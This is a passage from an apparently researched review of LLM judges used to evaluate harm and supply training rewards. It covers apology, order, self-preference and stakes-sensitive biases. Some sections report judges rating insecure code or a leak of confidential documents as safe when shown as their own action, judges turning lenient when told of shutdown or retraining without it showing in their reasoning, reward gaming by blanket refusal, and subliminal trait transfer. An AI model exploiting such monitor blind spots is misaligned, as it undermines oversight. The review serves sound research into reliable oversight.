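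Before this tuning, the judges seem to have been lenient. The best cut-off without worked examples was 1.1. With the weights used there, a reply failed if even one judge gave it a 2, which the rubric describes as benign content that is perhaps borderline. The judges scored many of the replies that people rejected only slightly above the bottom of the scale. A developer who used the raw scores as a reward would therefore penalise those replies only slightly.

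Worked examples helped, and so did having the judges rate whether the model had recognised the hidden risk in the prompt before they rated the reply. Without that first rating, kappa fell from 0.55 to 0.51.

The researchers also tested a dummy model that answered every prompt with "Sorry, I cannot help with that request." The panel accepted 99.9% of its replies. The researchers reasonably took this as a sign that the judges were assessing the replies and not just reacting to alarming prompts. But some of the prompts come from children in crisis. One user writes at 3am with suicidal thoughts, after a crisis hotline has kept them waiting. Under the human annotators' instructions, a reply is unacceptable if it fails to redirect a user who needs redirecting. The judges instead score whether a reply contains harmful material, which this refusal does not.

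Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answered that user with a long guide to coping with the worst moments, and the panel marked the reply unacceptable. Bentley and colleagues' rubric counts evidence-based coping strategies as part of best practice if the chatbot also gives crisis resources. Its most serious rating is reserved for a chatbot that gives no crisis resources when someone needs them. Specialists helped develop both standards, but the two would reward nearly opposite behaviour. The users' ages may explain part of the difference.

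Krishna-Kumar and colleagues built their panel to evaluate models, for use alongside tests that penalise needless refusals. If a developer used the panel's score as the only reward, a model could earn a nearly perfect score by refusing every child who asked for help.

### False alarms in counselling

The panel in *CAREBench* never had to recognise a harmless request, because every prompt was one that a model should decline or redirect. *MHSafeEval* provides a small test of false alarms. Two counselling experts labelled 100 dialogues, and the judge was GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model. The paper reports only percentages, but they are precise enough to recover the counts. (The totals leave out dialogues on which an expert was neutral.)

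| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogues the expert called harmful | 82 | 67 |
| Of these, the judge missed | 7 | 4 |
| Dialogues the expert called harmless | 9 | 23 |
| Of these, the judge flagged | 5 | 14 |

The judge flagged more than half of the dialogues that each expert considered harmless. Those dialogues were few, and they came from attempts to provoke harm, so many may have been borderline. The false-alarm rate on everyday conversations could be much lower.

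Rad and colleagues' J is the share of good responses a judge accepts minus the share of bad ones it accepts. For this judge, J is 0.36 when expert A's labels are the reference and 0.33 when expert B's are. Both values are above zero, so a policy trained with this judge as its reward would still improve, though slowly, if the judge's errors were random. But if the judge consistently flags something that good counsellors do, such as asking a client to explain a worrying belief, the policy will stop doing it.

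The experts also disagreed with each other. It follows from the same percentages that they agreed on between 72% and 81% of the dialogues on which both gave a verdict, while the judge agreed with expert A on 87% and with expert B on 80%. The experts agreed least on three kinds of harm, all involving a counsellor who goes along with a problem instead of starting it. In one example, the counsellor asks a client who has been skipping classes whether a future lawyer should behave like that. The annotators didn't recognise this as blame at first.

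Such disagreement is a reason not to treat one specialist's verdict as the truth. In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025), three experts with psychiatric training rated the same 1,000 conversations as the model judges did, and the researchers used the experts' ratings only as a baseline.

Model judges can also be too generous about mental health. *PsychoSafe* had a judge and two people, one of them a PhD student in psychology, rate on a five-point scale how well refusals drew on psychology. The judge's scores were 0.56 points higher than one person's and 0.94 higher than the other's. The researchers suspect that the people compared each reply with psychological theory in general, while the judge assessed whether it was reasonable given the little the user had said. They leave open which standard is better. Either way, training on the judge's scores would put less pressure on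 a policy to improve its use of psychology, because those scores were already fairly high.

### When two judges disagree

*MHSafeEval* also had a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judge the counsellors' replies again. The two judges agreed on whether a reply was harmful between 41% and 62% of the time, depending on which model played the counsellor. For five of the eight counsellor models, the researchers could not distinguish the agreement rate from a coin toss.

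The agreement rate between the judges measures something different from the comparison with the experts, though it sounds worse. If one judge flags 95% of replies and another flags 50%, they can agree on at most 55%, even if they rank the replies from best to worst in the same order. The agreement rate therefore doesn't show whether the judges differed mainly in how strict they were or in which harms they detected, and it doesn't show which judge was wrong. The comparison with the experts covered only GPT-4o-mini's verdicts.

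In *EMPATH* (2026), a test of emotional-support chatbots, one judge model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI scored the same 57 conversations. The OpenAI judge was stricter, but the correlation between their scores was 0.84, and both ranked the chatbots in the same order. Training on comparisons between replies would largely cancel a constant difference in strictness, since it affects both replies equally. A developer who sets a pass mark would need a different one for each judge.

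### Medicine and local knowledge

Evidence from medicine is mixed. According to the psychosis study, Bedi and colleagues had three models grade a wide range of medical tasks, and the panel agreed with clinicians more than clinicians agreed with each other. The same paper cites Szymanski and colleagues, who urge developers to keep human judges in fields that require expertise, such as dietetics. A judge could easily do well on average across many tasks and still regularly overlook missing doses. To test this, researchers could remove one essential warning from each of a set of otherwise sound answers and count how often the judge and a group of doctors noticed.

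Comparisons with specialists are even scarcer for harms that depend on culture. *EMPATH* had two licensed psychologists compare 50 synthetic conversations in Mexican Spanish without knowing which chatbot had produced them, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored the same conversations. But the psychologists said which conversation they preferred, and a preference can depend on warmth or fluency as much as on harm. *IndicSafe*, discussed earlier, found that GPT-4o agreed with annotators less on caste and gender discrimination than on harmful instructions. A lack of local knowledge could explain the gap, but discrimination may also be harder to judge in any culture.

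It would be easier to test whether the judge accounts for local law. A researcher could take the advice to record a landlord, change only the user's state, and see whether the judge's verdict changes with the law.

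## Whether authorship, wording or stakes change a judge's verdict

In the landlord test, the law changes, so a good judge's verdict should change too. More often, researchers keep the content of a response constant, change something that has no bearing on harm, and count the verdicts that change. They might add an apology, swap the order of two responses, present a response as the judge's own work, or mention what will happen to a model that scores badly. These tests avoid disputes over human labels because nobody has to decide how harmful the response is. But a judge can pass them all and still be wrong, for example if it consistently fails to detect a missing dose.

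Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, separate two kinds of failure by writing the verdict as

verdict = f(Q, Z, C)

where Q is how well each response does the task, Z stands for irrelevant features such as tone or length, and C is the context in which the judge sees the responses. A judge that accepts 7 as the square root of 36 has misread Q, which is an *error*. A *bias* is a verdict that shifts with Z or C while Q stays the same. Their benchmark covers 12 biases. It adds an irrelevant feature to pairs of responses that people had already ranked, discards pairs where the addition changed which response was better, and counts only verdicts that the judge got right beforehand. The researchers tested 18 judges and found significant biases, which varied from judge to judge. The pairs came from general preference data, so the result is only indirectly about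 harm.

### An apology in front of a harmful answer

In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) ran such tests on harm, using 11 judges from five model families and 2,303 pairs of responses to prompts about misinformation, self-harm, toxicity, sexual content and child sexual abuse material. Three people labelled each pair.

In one example, a user asks for tweets claiming that chemtrails are real, and the response contains them. The researchers add an opening sentence in which the chatbot apologises and says it can't respond. The tweets are unchanged, so the response is as harmful as before.

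They measured the effect in two ways. First, they paired each response with its own altered copy and asked the judge which was safer, or whether the two were tied. The right answer was always a tie. Second, they took real pairs from two different models, added the apology to every response from one of them, and measured how much that model's win rate changed. They averaged the results of both tests over the two orders of presentation. The table gives results for seven of the judges, along with the effect of order alone.

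| Judge | Apology, near-identical pairs | Apology, real pairs | Order, real pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | +97 | +15 | −4 |
| GPT-4o | +83 | +13 | −15 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | +67 | +10 | −29 |
| Llama 3 70B | +66 | +6 | +18 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | +46 | +4 | −16 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | +1 | +13 |
| Command R | −49 | −8 | 0 |

The first column is the percentage of pairs in which the judge chose the apologetic copy minus the percentage in which it chose the original, so GPT-4 Turbo chose the apologetic copy at least 97% of the time (the abstract gives 98%). The other columns are changes in win rate, in percentage points. A positive figure for order means the judge favoured whichever response came first.

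The effect is much smaller in real pairs because the responses differ in other ways. When two responses are otherwise the same, even a slight preference can decide every pair. But 15 percentage points is still a large effect. If the two models had started level, the apology would have raised one from 50% to 65%, a gap of about 0.6 points under the Bradley-Terry model. One could defend a slight preference for the apology because it at least signals disapproval, but the user still gets all the tweets.

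The judges agreed with the majority of the human labels on 62% to 71% of pairs, and higher agreement did not reliably go with resistance to these changes. A judge can agree with people for the wrong reason. Suppose that half the responses in a test are safe, that 80% of the safe ones contain an apology, and that none of the harmful ones do. A program that simply searched for the word "sorry" would agree with people 90% of the time. It would fail as soon as a harmful response contained an apology. (The numbers are invented.)

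GPT-4 Turbo also changed 5.7% of its verdicts when Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant ran the same prompts twice at the setting that is supposed to remove randomness. These changes largely cancelled out, so win rates moved by less than a point. The judges all date from 2024 or earlier, and a current judge may handle an apology added to an answer better.

### Order and length

The order of the responses affected real pairs more than the apology did, and judges leaned in opposite directions. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested judges from four older open-weight families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) on general tasks. Swapping the order changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs overall and in 78.8% when Gemma was the judge.

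Carelessness can't explain a rate that high. Suppose a judge has a stable preference but picks the response it prefers only with probability p each time. It then reverses itself with probability 2p(1 − p), which never exceeds one half. A judge that ignores content and picks the first response with probability q produces different winners with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

which can go all the way up to 1. Gemma's 78.8% corresponds to a q of about 0.88.

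Averaging over both orders, as Lee and colleagues did, cancels the effect of position, but a pair becomes a tie if its verdict reverses when the order is swapped. A developer using this Gemma judge would need two verdicts per pair and would learn nothing from nearly four pairs in five.

Length affected verdicts less than earlier studies suggested. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant had a model lengthen responses without changing what they said, and win rates between real models moved by less than 2.5 points. In near-identical pairs, most of the judges that showed a length preference favoured the shorter version. The earlier studies had found that judges favour long responses, but those responses could also contain more information. A judge that rewards extra content may still encourage a policy to write more, even if it does not reward padding.

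### When the judge sees its own earlier turn

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested whether a model judges an action differently when the action appears in the assistant's turns of a conversation, where the model's own words appear. They used 10 models by the paper's count, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

In the baseline format, the user shows the model an action in a fresh conversation and asks for a rating. In a second format, the action appears as the model's own previous turn, and the user asks for the rating next. In a third, the model writes the action and rates it within a single response. Most tests involved code or the use of software tools. In one test, the researchers planted misleading comments in a code repository, kept the cases where a model had followed them and written insecure code, and asked how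 risky the code was.

Models often rated the same action as safer or more correct when it appeared as their own work. In one setting, they were five times as likely to approve insecure code when it appeared as their own. In a simulation where an assistant could leak confidential documents by email, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a real leak at 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh conversation, but at 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Large shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer.

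Merely telling the model who had written the code had little effect. In the fresh format, average ratings stayed within about half a point out of 10 whether the prompt attributed the code to the model itself, to another model or to nobody.

The bias also made models worse at telling good work from bad. Code patches either pass their tests or fail them, so the researchers could measure this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. GPT-5 scored 0.99 on its own patches in the fresh format, 0.92 when they appeared as its previous turn, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated them in one response. This means it ranked about 1% of pairs wrongly in the first case and 11% in the last. Most of the decline came from higher ratings for faulty patches.

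When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches in the same two formats, its AUROC stayed at 0.99, so the format alone doesn't explain the drop. Developers usually test a judge on a fixed set of examples that other models or people wrote, and such a test could miss this bias. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason did not consistently reduce the bias.

These AUROC figures are for code, and harm has no equivalent set of correct answers. Models rated identical essays on ethical questions as less harmful when the format presented them as the model's own, although the effect was less consistent across models. Moving the response into a fresh conversation mostly avoids the bias. In *Constitutional AI*, the judge that supplied the preference labels already saw responses in a fresh conversation, but the model that wrote the critiques was critiquing its own previous answer.

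### Favouring its own answers

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to choose its own responses more often than their quality warrants. Khullar and colleagues report that *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that GPT-4 could recognise its own writing and that this recognition was related to self-preference.

The difficulty is that a good model's answers may deserve to win. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, express this with the Bradley-Terry model. If δ is the real difference in quality between the judge's answer and a rival's, and b is the judge's bias towards its own, then

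chance that the judge picks its own answer = σ(δ + b)

A high value could come from either term, so the researchers subtract σ(δ), the rate at which an unbiased judge would pick the same answer, and average the difference over many questions. They estimate σ(δ) from the verdicts of three other models, which matched human verdicts on 74 of 100 test pairs.

Subtracting the reference models' preference rate can reverse a finding of self-preference. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct preferred its own answers to those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct 52.3% of the time, but the three reference models preferred Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so Qwen slightly underrated itself. It would have seemed to favour itself mildly if compared only with the Llama model, which preferred Qwen's answers 50.0% of the time when judging the same answers.

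Large models generally showed little self-preference on this measure, while small ones showed a lot. Qwen2.5 showed a bias of 2.1 points with 14 billion parameters and 41.7 points with half a billion. The higher figure may have little to do with favouritism, however. If a tiny model's answers deserve to beat a much larger model's 8% of the time, but it judges at random, it will pick its own answers half the time and appear to have a 42-point bias, which Zhou and colleagues would call an error.

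Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, separated self-preference from a judge's incompetence. They had 20 models answer 100 general questions, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer. Each model then judged pairs in which its own answer and another model's had nearly equal scores. The researchers measured the rate at which the judge chose its own answer in both orders, then subtracted the rate at which it chose an arbitrarily designated answer when other models had written both answers.

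Eight of the 20 models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer 74.1% of the time, against a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19.3% of the time, against a baseline of 42.2%. Seven of the models couldn't reliably pick the better answer even when the scores were far apart, so their results mean little. Among the other 13, six clearly favoured themselves, four clearly disfavoured themselves and three did neither, so being able to recognise the better answer did not make a judge neutral.

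Yang and colleagues say that subtracting their baseline removes a judge's general style preferences, but the subtraction seems mainly to correct for inconsistent verdicts. Either answer in a baseline pair can be the designated one, so a preference for numbered lists would raise and lower the baseline equally. A judge that prefers numbered lists and also writes them would therefore still appear to favour its own answers. For a developer using the judge as a reward, it may not matter much whether the judge is favouring its own answers or numbered lists, because the policy would get the same extra reward for numbered lists either way.

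None of these studies measured self-preference on harm. A judge might favour its own style of refusal as it favours its own style of explanation, but that needs a separate test.

### Preference within a family

In most self-judgement, the judge and the policy are related but different models. Awuni and colleagues tested whether a judge favours answers from related models. For each of 194 prompts, judges from each of the four families compared answers from every pair of families in both orders, giving 9,312 verdicts. No judge rated its own answers.

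To measure whether judges favour their own family's answers, the researchers held the answers constant and compared judges. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% support, while the other judges gave them 54.4%. For Yi's answers, the figures were 49.7% and 42.1%, so both judges favoured their own family by 7.6 points. Comparing the support each judge gave its own family with the support it gave the others would put the bias at 16 points for Qwen and zero for Yi. That calculation mostly measures answer quality, because Qwen's answers were the best of the four and Yi's the worst.

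All four families showed this preference, which averaged 6.7 points, or about 0.27 on the Bradley-Terry scale. It persisted when the researchers adjusted for human verdicts on a sample of the pairs, although the two people whose labels they used agreed only moderately (kappa 0.48).

Familiarity may account for much of a judge's preference for text from its own model family. Such text was about twice as predictable to the judge, word for word, as text from other families. Adding predictability to the statistical model cut the estimated family effect by 61%. The researchers warn that this doesn't establish a cause, since a third factor could make text both easier to predict and better in the judge's view.

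Other evidence suggests that the preference isn't large everywhere. In *EMPATH*, the test of emotional-support chatbots described earlier, judges from Anthropic and OpenAI ranked the chatbots in the same order. A strong preference for their own companies' models would tend to produce different rankings. But this is a weak check, because an advantage of 6.7 points wouldn't change the order of chatbots whose scores differ by more than that. When Awuni and colleagues' experiment was repeated with smaller judges at full numerical precision, the effects for Qwen and Llama were also too small to distinguish clearly from zero.

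The main experiment used model families from 2024 and tasks that were not about harm. It is therefore unknown whether a current judge is more lenient towards a harmful response from a related model, which is the case that matters most for self-judgement.

### Telling the judge what is at stake

A judge may also know or guess what its verdicts are for. In half of Zhong's self-rewarding runs, the scoring prompt mentioned that the model was being trained. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested whether such knowledge changes the verdict.

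They assembled 1,520 responses of four kinds: safe answers, refusals, overtly harmful answers, and ambiguous ones whose harm a lenient judge might excuse. One ambiguous answer explains which household chemicals react dangerously but leaves out the warnings in its safe counterpart. Three judges marked every response as safe or unsafe under four conditions, giving 18,240 verdicts. One condition mentioned no consequences. In the others, they told the judge in a short added note that low-scoring models would be retrained, that low-scoring models would be shut down permanently, or that high-scoring models would be released to millions of users.

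The effects were generally largest on the ambiguous answers to prompts from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The table shows the share of these answers that each judge marked as unsafe.

| Judge | No stakes | Retraining | Shutdown | Wide release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 33.1% | 26.0% | 30.8% | 23.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 31.3% |

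The largest drop, from 33.1% to 23.3%, is 9.8 points, or about 15 responses out of 150. The first column is arguably more worrying because, even with no mention of stakes, the judges passed more than 60% of the answers that the researchers had generated to be subtly harmful. Some of those verdicts may have been reasonable, since the researchers meant the answers to be ambiguous, but a judge this lenient would give a weak signal against omitted warnings.

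The shift towards leniency was much less consistent on WildGuard, the study's other safety set. For each set, the paper's detailed tables contain 36 comparisons with the no-stakes condition. On HarmBench, verdicts became more lenient in 30 of them and stricter in three. On WildGuard, they became more lenient in 16 and stricter in 13. Averaging each set of 36 gives a drop of 2.7 points on HarmBench and 0.5 points on WildGuard, which is smaller than the paper's summary implies. (A third set, on general quality, had some larger shifts.)

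Leniency was sometimes correct. Qwen wrongly marked 7.3% of the safe HarmBench answers as unsafe when stakes were mentioned, down from 10% when they weren't. If the note makes a judge equally lenient towards every response, pairwise comparisons would largely cancel the effect, as they do with a strict judge.

Verdicts usually became more lenient when judges were told that the model might be widely released. The researchers had expected stricter verdicts, because wide release would increase the damage from approving a harmful model. They suggest that any talk of consequences triggers a habit of avoiding conflict. More simply, the judges may have reacted to the mention of an official evaluation, or just to a longer prompt. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because none of its four conditions mentioned an evaluation without also mentioning consequences.

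DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers. The researchers searched that reasoning for references to the stakes and found none in 4,560 verdicts. If that is right, a developer who reads a judge's reasoning will not detect this kind of influence. But the researchers searched by keyword, which would miss many paraphrases. The keywords also included ordinary words such as "consequence" and "permanently", which should turn up occasionally in thousands of discussions of harmful answers, so a count of exactly zero is odd enough that someone should check a sample by hand. The researchers tested three open-weight judges from 2024 and early 2025 and no proprietary models.

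### What panels and debiasing leave behind

A panel of judges can cancel biases that point in different directions. Partly for this reason, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant took the majority verdict of three judges: Command R Plus, which barely reacted to apologies, and Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, which favoured opposite positions. This panel was more robust than a typical single judge and than panels of all the large or all the small models, and it agreed with people about as well as the best single judges did.

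It remained sensitive to apologies and to order. Nine of the 11 judges favoured apologies in near-identical pairs, including two of the three on this panel, so the vote couldn't cancel that bias. Awuni and colleagues cite Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) for the related point that correlated errors shrink a panel. A standard formula gives the number of independent judges to which n equally correlated judges are equivalent:

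n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.44, the answer is two. The choice of members matters too. Awuni and colleagues compared a panel balanced across the four families with panels in which a judge shared a family with one of the candidates, and 18.5% of the outcomes differed.

Another approach is to change what the judge is asked. Yang and colleagues had judges choose the better answer on each of five criteria, such as accuracy and clarity, and took the majority of the five choices. This reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5% in four strongly biased judges, though the reduction was 69.9% for LongCat and much smaller for the other three. Asking a judge to explain its reasoning first did not reliably help, and sometimes made the bias slightly worse. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest asking narrower questions about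 harm, such as whether a response contains misinformation, but they did not test this.

Developers can also remove the cue. Chen and colleagues had a third model rewrite both answers in the same style before judging. Self-preference fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points in the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B and from 3.3 to 1.4 points in its 70-billion-parameter counterpart. Rewriting is riskier for judgements of harm, because the rewriter might add a missing warning or soften an insult, and the judge would then assess different content from what the policy wrote.

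Zhou and colleagues instead trained judges on examples in which the worse response carried a misleading feature. They report that this reduced the biases while largely preserving the judges' general ability. Like the corrections for known biases described earlier, this works only for features someone has already identified.

Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, offer a mathematical guarantee. They first measure how far a judge's scores move under irrelevant changes, such as reformatting a response. They then pull all the scores towards a central value and add random noise. If M(D) is the resulting set of scores and M(D′) is the set after an irrelevant change to one response, the method ensures that

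P( distance between M(D) and M(D′) > τ ) ≤ δ

for a tolerance τ and a failure probability δ that the developer chooses. With four older judges, including GPT-4o-mini, the adjusted scores kept a correlation of between 61% and 99% with the original rankings. The guarantee applies to one fixed batch of responses and to biases no larger than those the developer has measured.

Pulling scores toward the centre also limits the effect of a bias, but the bias still favours the same responses. Suppose a judge adds a point to every response that opens with an apology. Pulling the scores halfway to the centre cuts that bonus to half a point, but it halves the real differences in quality too. Over many responses the noise averages out, but the half-point bonus remains.

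## How a judge's bias reaches the trained model

A bias that survives debiasing matters for training only if it changes the policy. It can fade when the reward model learns from the judge's verdicts or when the policy learns from the reward model, and the reward model can also add new biases. Few experiments have traced a single bias from judge to policy. Most of those used a preference for a particular animal because it is easy to measure, so the evidence about harm is largely indirect.

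### What a reward model inherits

Christian and colleagues found that Llama-based reward models favour words about achievement and independence, while Gemma-based ones favour words about relationships. Psychologists call these two kinds of value *agency* and *communion*. The models scored words as answers to 54 prompts, half asking for the best or greatest thing and half for the worst. The pattern reversed for the "worst" prompts, so the models were not simply scoring familiar words highly.

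The difference between Gemma-based and Llama-based models is relative, since both had more words about communion (relationships) than about agency (achievement) among their ten top-scoring words. Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

To find the source, the researchers looked at the language models underneath. The same split appeared in the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to these words, both in the versions tuned to follow instructions and in the pretrained ones. They also ran the formula for the best policy backwards. Any two language models define a reward that would turn the first into the second:

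r(x, y) = β × log[ π₂(y | x) / π₁(y | x) ] + c(x)

where c(x) is a constant for each prompt. With Gemma as π₁ and Llama as π₂, the highest rewards go to words that Llama favours more than Gemma does. The raw ratio exaggerates words that neither model would ever say, so the researchers multiplied its logarithm by the word's average probability under the two models. A word that goes from 10% to 40% then scores 0.35, while one that goes from one in a billion to one in a million scores almost nothing. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, and the gap generally grew with model size.

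The researchers then trained their own reward models from the two small models, using the same data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between Llama and Gemma narrowed early on, levelled off about a third of the way through and never closed. They also trained on subsets of a second dataset, ranging from 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, and needed roughly 100,000 pairs to reduce the difference. A reward model based on Qwen2.5 leaned even further towards communion than Gemma, and still differed from the other two at the largest amount of data. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs. That team's training method preserves the language model's ability to write, and may also preserve its leanings.

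Enough preference data can therefore remove at least one inherited bias. The reward model in *Constitutional AI* learned from about 318,000 comparisons, well above the 100,000 mark. But more than half of those labels came from a judge in the same series of models, and the judge's labels can't correct a bias it shares with the reward model. More AI labels would only teach the reward model to follow the judge more closely.

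Word rankings are a narrow measure of values. The study's closest measure of harm was a list of words about care, which Gemma-based models ranked higher than Llama-based models did. A higher rank for "compassion" doesn't show whether a reward model would detect a missing dose. An earlier study by some of the same researchers found similar patterns in answers several words long, still far shorter than an assistant's usual reply. The researchers also did not train policies on their reward models, so the effect on behaviour is still a prediction. The models date from 2024.

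### Better benchmark scores, uneven bias

Developers often choose a reward model by its score on RewardBench, a standard test of whether the model prefers the better of two responses. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, asked whether a high score also means less social bias. They tested 27 models, including some policies that can serve as reward models, and studied five strong ones in detail.

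In one test, each model chose between a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical continuation of a short text. Skywork-8B, a Llama-based reward model, looked almost neutral overall. The paper reports log-odds, which convert to these percentages:

| Kind of stereotype | Pairs | Anti-stereotypical continuation scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 242 | 36% |
| Profession | 827 | 42% |
| Race | 976 | 57% |
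| Religion | 78 | 60% |
| All | 2,123 | 49% |

The total is near neutral because opposite biases cancel out, so it would be of little use to a developer. A policy trained on this reward could become more stereotyped about women and less stereotyped about race. The figure for religion is uncertain because it comes from only 78 pairs.

Among the 24 models with RewardBench scores, those with higher scores tended to be better at avoiding stereotypes about race (correlation 0.56) and religion (0.52). For gender the correlation was −0.37, too weak to rule out chance. In a second gender test, which compared sentences that differed only in their pronouns, the size of the bias was unrelated to the benchmark score (−0.09). The correlations for race and religion disappeared in comparisons within the same base family, so the choice of base model seems to matter more than the benchmark score, which agrees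 with Christian and colleagues' findings. The direction of the pronoun bias varied between reward models, and Ghazaryan and Dönmez suspect that it depends largely on the individual training run.

Two tests of the same bias can also give different results. ArmoRM-8B showed almost no preference between male and female pronouns, but it preferred the gender stereotype in 67% of pairs on the first test, more than any of the other four models. Wording also affected the results, as an explicit instruction to complete the sentence reduced Skywork-8B's preference for male pronouns from 73% of pairs to 61%.

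The study also tested harm directly, using 1,183 pairs of safe and unsafe responses. The five models preferred the safe response between 84% and 92% of the time, and models with higher RewardBench scores tended to do better. Discrimination was the weakest category for four of the five, and two of them got only 76% of those pairs right. RewardBench is therefore a reasonable guide to overt harm but a poor one to gender bias. The researchers did not train policies on these reward models, so nobody knows how much of the stereotyping would reach an assistant's answers.

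A model that avoids stereotypes doesn't always have better judgement, either. InternLM2-7B was the only one of the five models that clearly favoured anti-stereotypical continuations overall, but it also preferred an irrelevant sentence to a relevant but stereotypical one in 56% of pairs. A policy trained on this preference might avoid stereotypes by changing the subject. Both preferences reversed when the prompt explicitly asked for a continuation, so they may reflect the test's format more than the model's values.

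### Errors that models have in common

A judge's mistake is more likely to reach the trained model if the other models in the process make the same one. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) measures how much models' errors overlap. Its measure works like kappa, but it calculates the agreement expected by chance from the two models' accuracies. The full version uses the probabilities that models give to each answer, but plain verdicts are enough to show how it works.

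Suppose that two judges each classify 90% of responses correctly as harmful or harmless. If their errors were unrelated, they would agree on 82% of responses and both be wrong on 1%. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is 0.5 and both are wrong on 5.5%. The second judge then misses more than half of the first judge's mistakes, where an independent one would miss a tenth. (The numbers are invented.)

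Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark 39 models' written answers to difficult exam questions without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled their own, even when the researchers controlled for each model's accuracy (partial correlations from 0.35 to 0.65). For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, but on a multiple-choice version of the exam, Qwen2.5-7B scored only 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%. The judge was probably accepting wrong answers that it would also have given.

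Using a judge from another company helps less as models improve. Goel and colleagues studied 130 models and found that the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they compared only models from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found this, along with higher correlations between models that shared a developer or a base architecture. It measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. That works for multiple-choice questions with several wrong options, but not for yes-or-no judgements of harm, where two judges that are both wrong always agree. Researchers would need a measure that corrects for chance agreement to compare judges of harm.

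The models in Goel and colleagues' study date from 2024, but newer judges show a similar pattern. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models and decision models, a different type of judge, made correlated errors when they marked work against a rubric. Upgrading to each vendor's higher tier did not remove the correlation. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even at higher reasoning effort. Neither this study nor the two from 2025 tested judgements of harm. The three studies make shared blind spots about harm more plausible, but can't show how common those are or which harms they affect.

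*Judging the Judges* (2026) warns that a policy trained against several judges can still inherit the errors they share. Discarding responses on which the judges disagree removes some noise, but the paper cautions that it may also remove the cases where only one judge detected a real danger.

Similarity between the judge and the policy also makes the result of training harder to check. A judge shows *preference leakage* when it favours a policy because the policy learned from that judge or from a related model. A policy trained on a judge's labels probably picks up some of the judge's errors, and Goel and colleagues found that judges favoured models that shared their errors. If a developer then tests the policy with the same judge, part of the score may reflect this similarity. Anthropic and Google mostly avoided the problem in their experiments on harm by having people give the final ratings,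 although a language model helped Google choose which versions of its policies to test.

### Students that outgrow their labels

A policy does not copy every mistake in its labels. In another experiment, Goel and colleagues fine-tuned small models on language tasks and used their answers to train larger ones. Over 180 runs, the larger models started at 75.1% accuracy and reached 82.5% after this training, although the small models averaged 79.2%.

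The supervisor got some questions wrong that the larger model could get right after training on correct answers. When the larger model was trained on the supervisor's answers instead, it still got 71.9% of these questions right. It evidently relied on what it had already learned and avoided many of the supervisor's errors.

The student improved more when it and its supervisor made different mistakes. The correlation between the models' similarity and the student's improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in their accuracy. This suggests that self-judgement is a poor way to correct errors a policy fails to recognise, because the judge's errors are the ones the policy is most likely to learn.

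The result may be too optimistic when applied to rewards. These students learned from a fixed set of labels, whereas reinforcement learning keeps generating new responses and reinforces those the judge overrates. The tasks also had correct answers that the larger model could partly work out without the labels. A policy that can already recognise that leaving out a warning is dangerous might not learn to do so from a judge that fails to penalise the omission, but nobody has tested this.

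### Traits that pass through unrelated data

*Subliminal Learning* (2025), by Cloud and colleagues, showed that a bias can pass from one model to another even when the training data is filtered for visible signs of it. According to *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), the researchers give a teacher model a preference for some animal, have it write sequences of numbers, filter the sequences and train a student model on them. The student comes to prefer the animal too, although the teacher's data contain only numbers.

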